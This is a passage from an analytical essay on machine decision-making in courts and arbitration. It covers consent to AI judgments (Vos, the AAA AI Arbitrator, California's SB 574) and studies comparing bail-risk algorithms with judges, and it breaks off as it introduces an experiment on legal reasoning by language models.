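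Both reasons for keeping a judge in charge assume that judges who receive machine advice still exercise their own judgement. Researchers can test this assumption with experiments and court records. If a judge adopts whatever the machine proposes, she does not use her knowledge of the case to correct its mistakes, and she answers for a ruling she did not make. The tenant would probably never find out that the machine had decided the case.

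## The case for machine decisions by consent

Supporters of consent think a machine may decide some disputes without a judge, as long as both sides agree and can still reach a judge afterwards. A court that needed a tenant's consent, for example, would have to tell her about the machine before it decided her case. The court would not have to pay a judge to check every draft, and nobody would have to pretend that a judge had made the decision. Defendants who trusted the machine more could choose it, and others could keep their judge.

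Sir Geoffrey Vos developed the best-known version of this view in speeches as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He was due to retire in autumn 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*.

### Vos's speeches

Vos called for a debate about which decisions machines may take and which they must never take in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (May 2025). He had once said that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives, but he now thought this too strong, because some people might want a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute. His favourite example is compensation for an injury. A claimant might rather have an AI calculate her damages on settled principles than wait two years for a judge to award much the same amount, especially if she could appeal the AI's decision to a judge.

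Vos still thinks courts are special because they are the last resort. If software miscalculates someone's pension, they can go to court, but they have nowhere else to go after that. He also relies on article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". He doubts that an AI can be one, because its training determines its answers and it has no empathy, though he can see both sides. The last-resort argument is stronger because, as he admits, people are products of their upbringing too. But it only supports keeping the final decision human, so a machine could still make the first one.

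In a February 2026 speech, *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, Vos (2026) asked whether people should be able to agree to machine decisions in civil or criminal cases, and even in appeals. He argued that most people will accept rougher justice in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. He also said that people have a fundamental right to have other people decide the final outcome, unless they have accepted another method in advance.

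Two months later, Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, gave Scottish judges five reasons why people will remain important to justice:

1. Human judges will still have to make the final appeal decisions about people's basic rights.
2. People must develop legal principles as society changes.
3. Machines decide quickly, but people need time, and help from other people, to understand and accept a decision.
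4. Justice depends on public confidence as much as on precise outcomes.
5. Modern life is complicated even for the young, so they will need lawyers to explain it.

Only the first two items on the list are clearly reasons for a human to decide. A lawyer can explain a machine's ruling to a client, and the public could gain confidence in machines. The list therefore suits a system in which machines handle routine cases while judges hear appeals and settle new points of law.

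Vos expects roughly this. He predicts that courts will at first use machines for routine cases only when the parties agree, but that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" because machines are so much quicker and cheaper. This is awkward for him, because in the same speech he wants people to give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", and someone who agrees to a machine judge the way most of us agree to a website's terms is not doing that.

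In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, delivered in August at the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Vos (2026) said that the rule of law requires resisting machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent. He saw no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to one. He also thought it quite likely that people would come to accept machine rulings in small disputes, at least at first instance, because of cost. He pointed to eBay as evidence that people already accept some machine decisions. It reportedly resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, though a buyer who loses can usually still sue.

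Vos thinks courts would need new legislation before they could impose machine rulings, and he leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. Much depends on what the appeal covers and how many losers use it. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 small claims a year and any loser can have a judge hear the case afresh. If 1,000 losers ask, judges save nine tenths of their hearings, but if 4,000 ask, many winners will have to wait for a second decision. If a court limited appeals to legal errors, no judge would consider who was telling the truth.

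### An AI arbitrator in practice

Vos's main example of consent comes from arbitration, in which the parties have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in late 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. It has since opened the system to similar commercial cases, according to the AAA's *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) reports that the AAA built the system on OpenAI's models and trained it on more than 1,500 past decisions.

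Imagine that a roofing firm claims $18,000 from a builder who says the work was late. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. Filing. The roofer describes the dispute online, agrees to the AI rules and pays $2,500.
2. Consent. The builder has ten working days to agree. If he refuses, the roofer gets the fee back. If their contract requires arbitration by the association, the case then moves to its ordinary procedure.
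3. Evidence. Each side uploads its arguments and documents. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct anything it has got wrong or left out.
4. The human arbitrator. The AI picks an arbitrator from the association's list, and either side can object to the choice. The arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, and edits the list of issues.
5. Analysis. The AI analyses each issue, for example whether the contract allowed for delays in bad weather, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
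6. Award. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs it.

Parties who choose the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The association nevertheless insists that a human decides every case. Since a person has to sign the award, the system is officially decision support, although the arbitrator sees the AI's view of each issue before writing a ruling. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge whom Feiner interviewed, worries about judges "letting the AI get to the answer first".

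The parties see the AI's summaries but never its analyses or draft award, so the roofer cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a glance. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* promises that accountability "stays human". But the parties agree not to hold the arbitrator liable or call her as a witness, so she answers for the award mainly to the association.

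The association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of at least 35%, figures it was already quoting in October 2025, before the launch, as results of early testing. Feiner reports a more ambitious projection of 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75. But if both sides used every deadline in the rules, the roofer's case would take more than nine weeks, so the speed depends partly on the builder's willingness to act before the deadlines.

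He may not be willing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) quotes Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive and a former chief justice of Michigan, describing great demand for the tool. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent.

The parties also have little access to a judge afterwards. American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, as the law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A human arbitrator is the roofer's main protection against a bad draft. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, doubts that courts would enforce an award without a human signature, even if both parties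 had wanted a machine to decide.

California is stricter than Vos. A law signed on 30 September 2026 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI and makes no exception for parties who agree, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The AAA opposed the bill. A January draft would have kept its AI arbitrator out of California, according to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026). The association could argue that an arbitrator who reviews every draft has delegated nothing. The bill's author, Senator Thomas Umberg, defended it by pointing out that AI is far from perfect. This is a reason to warn the roofer and the builder, but it doesn't explain why two businesses that understand the risk shouldn't be allowed to take it.

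### Estonia has no robot judge

Estonia has a semi-automated system for money claims up to €7,000, but human clerks oversee it, according to News Arena India's *AI shouldn’t be used to decide even ‘simple’ court cases* (2026). Many articles about AI in court nevertheless say that machines already decide small claims there. The story goes back to a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the government was designing a "robot judge" for disputes of less than €7,000. In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it had ever had such a project.

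Systems elsewhere also do not replace the judge. A court in Frankfurt has tested a program called Frauke in lawsuits by airline passengers. Judges there decide the case first, then assemble the written judgment from passages the program has prepared. Taiwan has tested a tool that drafts a complete ruling, with facts, reasons and verdict, in drink-driving and some fraud cases. A judge can issue the draft unchanged but has to approve it first.

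### Who can refuse

Consent means little if refusing costs too much. Suppose a woman has a claim for £8,000. She thinks she has an 80% chance of winning before a judge, who could hear her case in two years, and a 70% chance before a machine, which could rule this week. Her claim is worth £6,400 on average with the judge and £5,600 with the machine, but money in two years is worth less to her than money now, especially if she has to borrow while she waits. The table compares her with a company that has the same claim and can borrow more cheaply.

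| Claimant | Judge in two years | Judge in six months | Machine now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that borrows at 5% a year | £5,805 | £6,246 | £5,600 |
| Woman who borrows at 20% a year | £4,444 | £5,842 | £5,600 |

The company waits for the judge, while the woman chooses the machine. She would choose the judge too if the queue were only six months, so she consents more because of the queue than because of what she thinks of machines. A government that let its courts slow down could get many people to consent for the same reason.

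Article 6 offers some protection because it also guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time". A state that makes people wait for years may already be violating that right, and offering a machine instead would not restore it. A court could refuse to accept consent unless a judge was available within, say, six months and at no higher fee. That would make the choice freer, but the state would have to hire the judges that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

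A defendant who owes money often gains from a long wait for a human judge, unless the court adds enough interest, so he has a reason to refuse the machine. If both sides must agree to use it, he can block the quick ruling the claimant needs. One remedy would be to let an individual choose the machine and bind a company to that choice, though the company would then lose the human decision that Vos calls a fundamental right.

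Fully informed consent is also hard to obtain. The AAA offers a Resolution Simulator, which shows one party how an arbitrator might decide the case. If both sides used such a tool and trusted it, whoever expected to lose would usually refuse the machine and hope that a person would decide differently. People agree more readily before any dispute arises, when neither side knows who will benefit, but few of them read the clause they are agreeing to.

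The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar clause in 2018. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein could compete professionally only if she agreed to take disputes to arbitration. The court held that she had not accepted this freely, so the arbitrators had to meet the standards of article 6. If Vos is right that a machine cannot meet those standards, an employer in Europe could not impose machine rulings on staff by putting a clause in every contract.

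American law is more permissive of such clauses, and the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Both sides must currently opt in, but that protection would weaken if employers could include consent to AI in the employment contract.

People who agree to arbitrate don't necessarily agree to the use of AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of a video game company accused his arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court dismissed his challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether he should have had a say in the use of AI.

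### Consent to a machine's sentence

Criminal courts already let defendants give up important protections. Someone who pleads guilty gives up a trial, usually in the hope of a lighter sentence. England's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 goes a little further by allowing a procedure in which adults charged with certain minor offences plead guilty online and accept an automatic conviction with a fixed penalty. No magistrate decides the case, but none of these offences can lead to prison, and a court can set aside an unjust conviction.

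Consent is harder to defend when the sentence is prison. A man in custody who could be sentenced by a machine today or by a judge in four months has a strong reason to accept even a bad machine. Offering a shorter sentence for choosing the machine, as courts do for pleading guilty, would add to the pressure.

People other than the defendant also have an interest in how a court punishes him. In 1986 Australia's High Court held that a man accused of a federal offence could not choose trial by judge alone, because section 80 of the constitution requires a jury. Some of the judges reasoned that the jury protects the community as well as the accused. If a sentence has to express the community's condemnation, as Taylor argues, the decision to give up a human judge at sentencing isn't the defendant's alone either. Despite her enthusiasm, McCormack told Feiner that criminal cases and citizens' cases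 against the government should always stay in public courts.

Choice could also undo much of the consistency that makes machine sentencing attractive. In the hypothetical court where the right sentence for a burglary is 24 months, one judge gives 18 and the other 30. Suppose a perfect program always gives 24, and defendants know which judge they will get. Defendants facing the harsh judge choose the program, while the rest keep their 18 months. The average sentence falls to 21 months, three months too short, and the average squared error is 18, compared with zero if the program sentenced everybody. If prosecutors also had to agree, they would refuse whenever the judge was harsh, so nobody would use the program.

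### Judges for the rich, machines for the poor

The case of the woman who could not afford to wait illustrates a wider objection. The article in News Arena India warns of a two-tier system in which human judges hear some citizens' cases and machines handle the rest, and argues that only the first group would have the fair hearing that article 6 promises. Calling a case simple is itself a human decision, and a benefits claim that looks routine on paper may determine whether a family can pay its rent.

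McCormack answers that many people have no real access to justice now. She told Feiner that most small and medium American businesses cannot afford any legal help, and that a single dispute can ruin them. For a business that would otherwise abandon a good claim, a competent machine is an improvement. But the AAA's $2,500 fee limits this argument, since it would take half of a $5,000 claim.

People with small claims already get less attention from decision-makers. Since 2025 the American Arbitration Association has decided consumer cases worth $25,000 or less on documents alone, unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025). Before then, either side could ask for a hearing. A consumer who never meets the arbitrator loses less when a machine takes over than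 one who would have told her story in person. The objection is therefore weaker for documents-only cases, although this could equally be a reason to restore hearings.

Two tiers are also less troubling if the machine is as good as the judge. A rich company gains very little by waiting two years for a ruling no better than the machine's. But if people are right to value a human decision for its own sake, the poor would give up something the rich keep, however accurate the machine became. They might also find it harder to get back. Once most people with small claims had left for the machine, few voters would notice a shortage of judges, and the delays that had led those claimants to leave could get worse.

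### Whether people find machine judges fair

Letting litigants choose machine judges would fail in practice if they thought those judges so unfair that they never chose them. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of hypothetical legal proceedings. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

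Participants considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI. But a hearing or an understandable decision made the AI's proceedings seem fairer, and an AI judge that offered these could seem as fair as a human judge who didn't. Participants preferred humans more because they believed humans would be accurate and thorough than because they doubted an AI would let people have their say. This is surprising if the value of a human judge lies mainly in being heard by another person.

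Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found a similar preference in two experiments with 1,822 participants in total, reported in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023). Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. They trusted algorithms least in emotionally complicated cases. It therefore makes more sense to offer machine decisions in invoice disputes than in custody disputes.

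In a 2025 study, researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, asked people about judges who made bail and sentencing decisions using their own expertise, an AI system, or both. Overall, participants preferred judges who relied on expertise alone. But black participants tended to see the AI-assisted judge as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did, Feiner reports. The researchers suggest that black participants may hope AI will limit judges' discretion. If so, people's views of machine judges depend partly on how they expect human judges to treat them.

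These experiments measure what people think of hypothetical courts, and someone who has waited two years for a real one might answer differently. McCormack, who runs the organisation that offers the AI arbitrator, says parties like it because it checks that it has understood them, which makes them feel heard. They may feel less heard once they have lost. Vos points out that about half of all litigants lose, which makes it hard to measure their confidence in the process. A fairer test would compare people who lost before a machine with people who lost similar cases before a judge.

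### A moral reason or a habit

Sumption's worry that losing parties would resist a machine's ruling gives courts a practical reason for caution. But a feeling of unfairness may not show that anything is wrong with machine judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's participants preferred humans largely because they thought humans would be more accurate and thorough. That is a belief about facts, and it may already be false for some tasks. People who learned that a machine made fewer mistakes might lose much of their objection.

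Vos remembers a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept cameras enforcing speed limits, but attitudes changed. By 2026 he was telling judges that young people do not share their elders' hostility to machine rulings. Both examples suggest that some of today's resistance comes from habit.

But people can get used to bad things too. Vos himself observes that much of what people accept in everyday life "passes under the radar". If the public stopped objecting to machine judges because it had forgotten what a hearing was like, its acceptance would be poor evidence that nothing had been lost. The offenders Dhami described wanted a human judge even if that meant more errors, so better accuracy alone seems unlikely to change their minds.

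A court could find out how many litigants prefer a human judge by offering them a judge or a machine with the same wait and fee, and telling them how often each gets cases wrong. If most still chose the judge when the machine made fewer mistakes, they would be giving up accuracy for something else. Asking them why, and asking again after they had used the machine, would help show whether they valued a human decision or just distrusted something new.

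## Whether algorithms predict risk better than judges

Bail is the easiest place to start comparing how often judges and algorithms are wrong, because a released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. Even there, researchers have reached different answers. They have tested very different algorithms, and they can't observe whether the defendants whom judges detained would have come back.

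### Outcomes that nobody observes

The first difficulty is selective labels. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, so an algorithm gives them all the same score. Half have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back to court. The judge notices this, releases those 100 and jails the others.

| | Relative in court | No relative in court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
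| Judge's decision | Release | Jail |
| Would miss court if released | 10 | 50 |
| Missed dates in the court's records | 10 | None, because they are in jail |

The records contain outcomes only for the first group, so people like this appear to miss court 10% of the time. The true figure for all 200 is 30%. A researcher who applied the 10% to the people in jail would conclude that jailing those 100 people prevented 10 missed court dates, when it prevented 50. The algorithm would look better than the judge only because the judge used a fact that was missing from the data.

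If the judge had jailed the second group for something irrelevant, such as their clothes, both groups would have been equally risky and the 10% would have been right. To fill in the missing outcomes correctly, a researcher has to know whether the judge acted on useful information or on noise, and court records rarely show which. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* notes that every method of filling them in depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The problem affects building the tools as well as testing them, because earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that the tools are supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

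The second difficulty is that judges may have aims that researchers don't measure. Imagine a judge who jails a man because he has threatened a witness, although he would almost certainly come back for trial. She then releases a mother with a poor attendance record because nobody else can look after her baby. If a researcher counts only missed court dates, both decisions look like mistakes, and an algorithm that did the opposite would score better, even though the judge was not just trying to prevent missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges also have to consider deterrence and what the offender deserves.

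### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed both problems with bail records from New York City. New York suited the purpose because its law let judges consider only a narrow range of risks, chiefly that the defendant would not return to court. Under that law, jailing someone for any other reason officially counted as a mistake.

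New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers used this to deal with the missing outcomes. Over thousands of cases, lenient and strict judges should see the same mix of defendants, so the lenient judges' records show how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

In an example with invented numbers, a group of lenient judges and a group of strict judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judges release 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judges release 70, of whom 13 miss court. A researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judges released and has an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest for jail. Because those 20 actually went free, the researcher can look up what they did, and finds that eight missed court.

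| | People released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 70 | 13 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the algorithm's 20 | 70 | 10 |

The algorithm jails as many people as the strict judges but results in 10 missed court dates instead of 13. The comparison requires guessing how people would have behaved only for the ten whom even the lenient judges jailed. For defendants like them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much the judges had seen that was not in the data.

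In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A court could choose either gain or some of each, but not both in full. The word "crime" is slightly misleading because the study mainly counted missed court dates, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

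The researchers calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided past cases, but no New York court ever followed it. Both gains depend on releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and assumptions about how those people would have behaved can't be checked for anyone whom even lenient judges jailed. The results might also differ in a real court, where prosecutors could change the charges they brought once they knew how charges affected the score, and judges who still made the final decision could ignore the algorithm.

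The study is more convincing about where judges go wrong. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

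Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this model did better than the judges at reducing crime. It used the recorded facts as the judges usually did, but left out whatever else had influenced them in individual cases. If those other influences had mostly been useful information, leaving them out should have made the results worse. This is good evidence that noise harmed the New York judges' decisions more than what they saw in the courtroom helped.

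### Mistakes that no aim can explain

To compare all the judges together with one algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that the judges had the same aims and equally good private information. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) studied the New York data one judge at a time and dropped these assumptions.

The test checks whether a judge has ranked defendants in the wrong order by risk. Suppose she releases some young men with long records, and half of them miss court. She jails other men of the same age and race, of whom no more than 30% would have missed court, an upper limit estimated from lenient judges' cases. Anything useful she noticed in the courtroom should already be reflected in these rates, so it cannot justify her choices. Even if she prefers to be lenient with the young, she could have jailed the same number of young men and had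 fewer missed court dates.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) gives the details, covering the 25 judges who heard the most cases, almost 10,000 each on average. Between five and eight of them failed the test, depending on which characteristics the researchers thought the judges might care about. The count is a minimum, because a judge passes if any combination of aims and private information could justify her decisions. The share rises to at least 64% when the researchers count new arrests as well as missed court dates, although a judge who cared mainly about attendance could fail that version without being a poor forecaster.

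The test still needs some limit on what judges may care about, because without one any decision could pass. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances missing from the data could make the test give a wrong result. A single mother may be more likely than other defendants to miss a court date, and a judge may also be more reluctant to jail her. Releasing her would look like a prediction error even if the judge had assessed her risk correctly.

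All of the largest mistakes concerned people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. Every judge passed among the middle three fifths. Rambachan therefore simulated two ways of replacing the judges who had failed, and reported the results in a 2022 draft of the same paper. A statistical rule that decided only the cases at the two extremes never did worse than the judges and did up to 20% better. A rule that decided every case could do up to 25% worse. The results depended on how bad a policymaker considers an unnecessary jailing compared with a missed court date.

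These percentages compare worst cases. Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released, so Rambachan calculated the worst result consistent with the data for both the rule and the judges. Full replacement is riskier when the rule's worst case is worse than the judges', but this does not prove that the judges were better.

The results favour using a statistical rule for the clearest cases and leaving the rest to judges. The judges' clean record on people of middling risk is weak evidence of skill, however, because those people may be hard for anyone to tell apart. This arrangement would also have a machine jail the people with the highest scores, which is the kind of decision Walsh most wants humans to make. He would have less reason to object if the machine only released the people with the lowest scores, but a court that automated only those releases should expect a smaller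 gain than the simulated one. Rambachan and Ludwig describe replacement as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final decision.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin

Kleinberg's and Rambachan's algorithms exist only in research. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied the PSA, which courts use, and got a result less favorable to the algorithm.

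Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, choose between a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail. Some defendants pay the bail and leave, while others sign the bond but stay in custody for a different reason, so the judge's choice does not fully determine who is jailed. A local formula combines the PSA's scores with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend one of the two. The data come from a field trial, first described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), in which researchers randomly chose the cases where judges would see the PSA. Judges decided 943 of the cases without it.

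| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the PSA disagreed in 284 cases, or 30%. In 195 of them, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the researchers could see how those people behaved under a signature bond. They could not see this for the other 89, because the judge had required cash bail.

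The numbers still limit how accurate the PSA could have been. In the best case for the PSA, none of the 89 would have missed court after signing a bond. The PSA would then be right about all of them but wrong about everyone in the 195 who turned up. It would have made fewer mistakes than the judge overall only if more than 53 of the 195 missed court.

Ben-Michael and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation that also included the cases where judges saw the PSA. They found that the PSA alone misclassified significantly more people than the judges did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. In particular, it had more false positives, meaning people who would have had to post cash bail although they would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse than the judges, but language models have become far more capable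 since 2024, so that result is already dated.

Much of the PSA's poor performance may come from its threshold. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of the 943 cases, whereas judges imposed it in 25%. As in the example of 1,000 people under arrest, a stricter rule usually makes more mistakes, even if it ranks people as well as a judge does. The county might avoid many of these mistakes by raising the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. But a court that let the PSA decide bail would be using whatever threshold the county had chosen.

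The judges also worked in a smaller place than New York's, had a different choice to make and may have been better at it. The two studies are not enough to separate the effects of these differences. A finding that an algorithm outperformed judges in one city is weak evidence about a different algorithm in another city.

### Scoring sheets and machine learning

The PSA and, as far as outsiders can tell, COMPAS are scoring sheets rather than AI in the usual sense. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's designers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how strongly each of the nine factors is associated with bad outcomes, then rounded the results to whole numbers. The LSI-R, a 1990s questionnaire that is among the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation, is also a scoring sheet. Its designers took the formula from psychological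 theory and earlier research rather than having a computer learn it from data.

In machine learning, a computer tries many versions of a formula on past cases and keeps the one that predicts best. The result can be much more complicated than a points table. Kleinberg and colleagues used a method that builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree sorts people by simple questions, such as whether they are under 25 and whether they have missed court before. Rambachan averaged the predictions of two machine-learning models. These programs and language models are both AI by most definitions, but almost no court uses anything like them to forecast risk.

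More complicated methods do not seem to forecast much better than simple ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the simulation evidence mixed, and suggest that machine learning has little information to use when the only inputs are things like age, pending charges and criminal history. Its advantage is largest with richer material, such as text or video. A language model that read the whole file might therefore improve on a points table by more than the New York algorithms could, but the Dane County result is a reason not to assume so.

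AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, supports the same conclusion. The machine-learning model that Rambachan and Ludwig used had an AUC of 0.69, in the middle of the 0.64 to 0.73 range for pretrial instruments. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different places and cover different outcomes.

The PSA is at the bottom of that range, at about 0.64. According to *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), only about one in four people who score 5 out of 6 for missing court would miss it, and the 21-year-old accused of burglary scored 4.

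In data from Kentucky, a rule that released everyone would have been correct for 85% of defendants, although its AUC would be only 0.5. Both the 85% and the PSA's AUC of 0.64 come from data on defendants whom judges had released. The judges had presumably jailed many of the most obviously risky defendants, which may have made the rest harder to tell apart and the PSA look less accurate than it is.

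Results for other decisions vary more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing instruments with AUCs from 0.42, worse than a coin toss, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so some of the extreme figures are probably due to chance. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found an average AUC of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Very few studies report whether an instrument is well calibrated. This is a problem for Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision, because defendants would often be unable to tell whether a court had respected it.

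AUC can't show whether a tool beats a judge, because it is calculated from risk scores and judges only decide whether to release or jail. An AUC of 0.69 is modest, but Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggest that a tool with modest accuracy can still improve on judges who treat defendants with a 48% risk and a 75% risk nearly alike. The algorithm's advantage in the New York simulation may be due more to how hard judges find this task than to how good the algorithm was.

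### Facts missing from the data

Judges in other cities also seem to follow simple rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The researchers looked for a small decision tree that reproduced each magistrate's rulings from facts such as the defendant's age and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, they found one that matched at least 85% of the decisions.

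This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always refused to release people on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, would have matched 82.5% of the magistrates' decisions. The 85% also leaves out decisions that contradicted every good tree, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate.

Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of those unexplained decisions. Each involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county that the data did not include, or a detail the magistrate mentioned that was missing from the database. A program that relied on the database would have had wrong or incomplete facts in all these cases. The researchers did not test whether the extra details improved forecasts, but a person who can notice that a record is wrong is clearly useful, whether a judge or a program then makes the decision.

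The researchers found that the same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Unless those two had different goals for bail, at least one must have badly misjudged how young defendants behave.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing facts by giving people and algorithms the same information. Participants, usually members of the public recruited online, read a short description of a defendant and predict whether the person will offend again. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people sometimes match COMPAS or a simple statistical model and sometimes do worse. The best-known result in the people's favour came from an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which participants learned after each case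 whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and participants in later studies were considerably less accurate without it.

These experiments are a poor guide to court in other ways too. The participants are not judges, and they receive a few relevant facts without the police reports, victims' statements and general confusion of a real hearing. This removes much of the noise that harms judges' forecasts, but it also removes information that the algorithm lacks and that might help judges.

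The best comparison that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found for sentencing is a simulation by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Since 2003, judges in Virginia have had an instrument that recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have sent fewer people to prison, and for less time, but with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, an assumption that was false for the 200 defendants with identical records. Even if the estimate is right, whether the change would have been an improvement depends on how much extra reoffending Virginia would accept to imprison fewer people.

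### Arrests and crimes

Most validation studies count a new arrest or a new conviction as reoffending. But the police never learn of many crimes, and they also arrest some innocent people. Where the police spend their time also affects how many crimes end in an arrest.

Suppose courts release 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 in each commit another crime. The police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 20 of the 30 there but only 10 in the second. An algorithm that learned from these arrests would estimate a risk of 20% in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second, although the true risk is 30% in both. It might make much the same error without using addresses, because people in the first neighbourhood would probably have longer arrest records.

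An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error, because the researchers would check the forecasts against the same kind of arrests. A judge who correctly treated the two neighbourhoods alike would appear to be the worse forecaster. This problem affects every comparison that relies on arrests. It also raises the question of which groups bear the errors, which concerns fairness as much as accuracy.

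Chiao's reply that judges also rely on arrest records applies here, but it shows only that judges could share the error. It does not help researchers find out whether algorithms or judges predict crime better, because they would need a record of crimes the police never discovered.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which a court records wherever the defendant lives. This strengthens the New York results, since missed dates were the main outcome there. A missed date is an imperfect measure too, because it can mean that a man fled the state or that he forgot the date. An algorithm that gave both men the same high score could be accurate and still lead a court to jail someone who might have needed only a text message reminder.

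## Whether following the law more strictly is better judging

Researchers cannot test legal rulings the way they test bail forecasts, because nothing that happens after an appeal shows whether the judges got the law right. They can instead write a case and decide in advance which ruling the law supports. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave language models two such cases that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. The best models followed the law much more closely than the judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this makes the models better judges.

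### A war crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn based their 2016 experiment on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whose army had supported Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. They asked 31 judges to uphold or reverse his conviction for aiding those crimes. Some judges received the tribunal's 2014 ruling that help need not be specifically directed at the crimes, which supported conviction. Others received its 2004 ruling that help must be specifically directed at the crimes, which supported acquittal.

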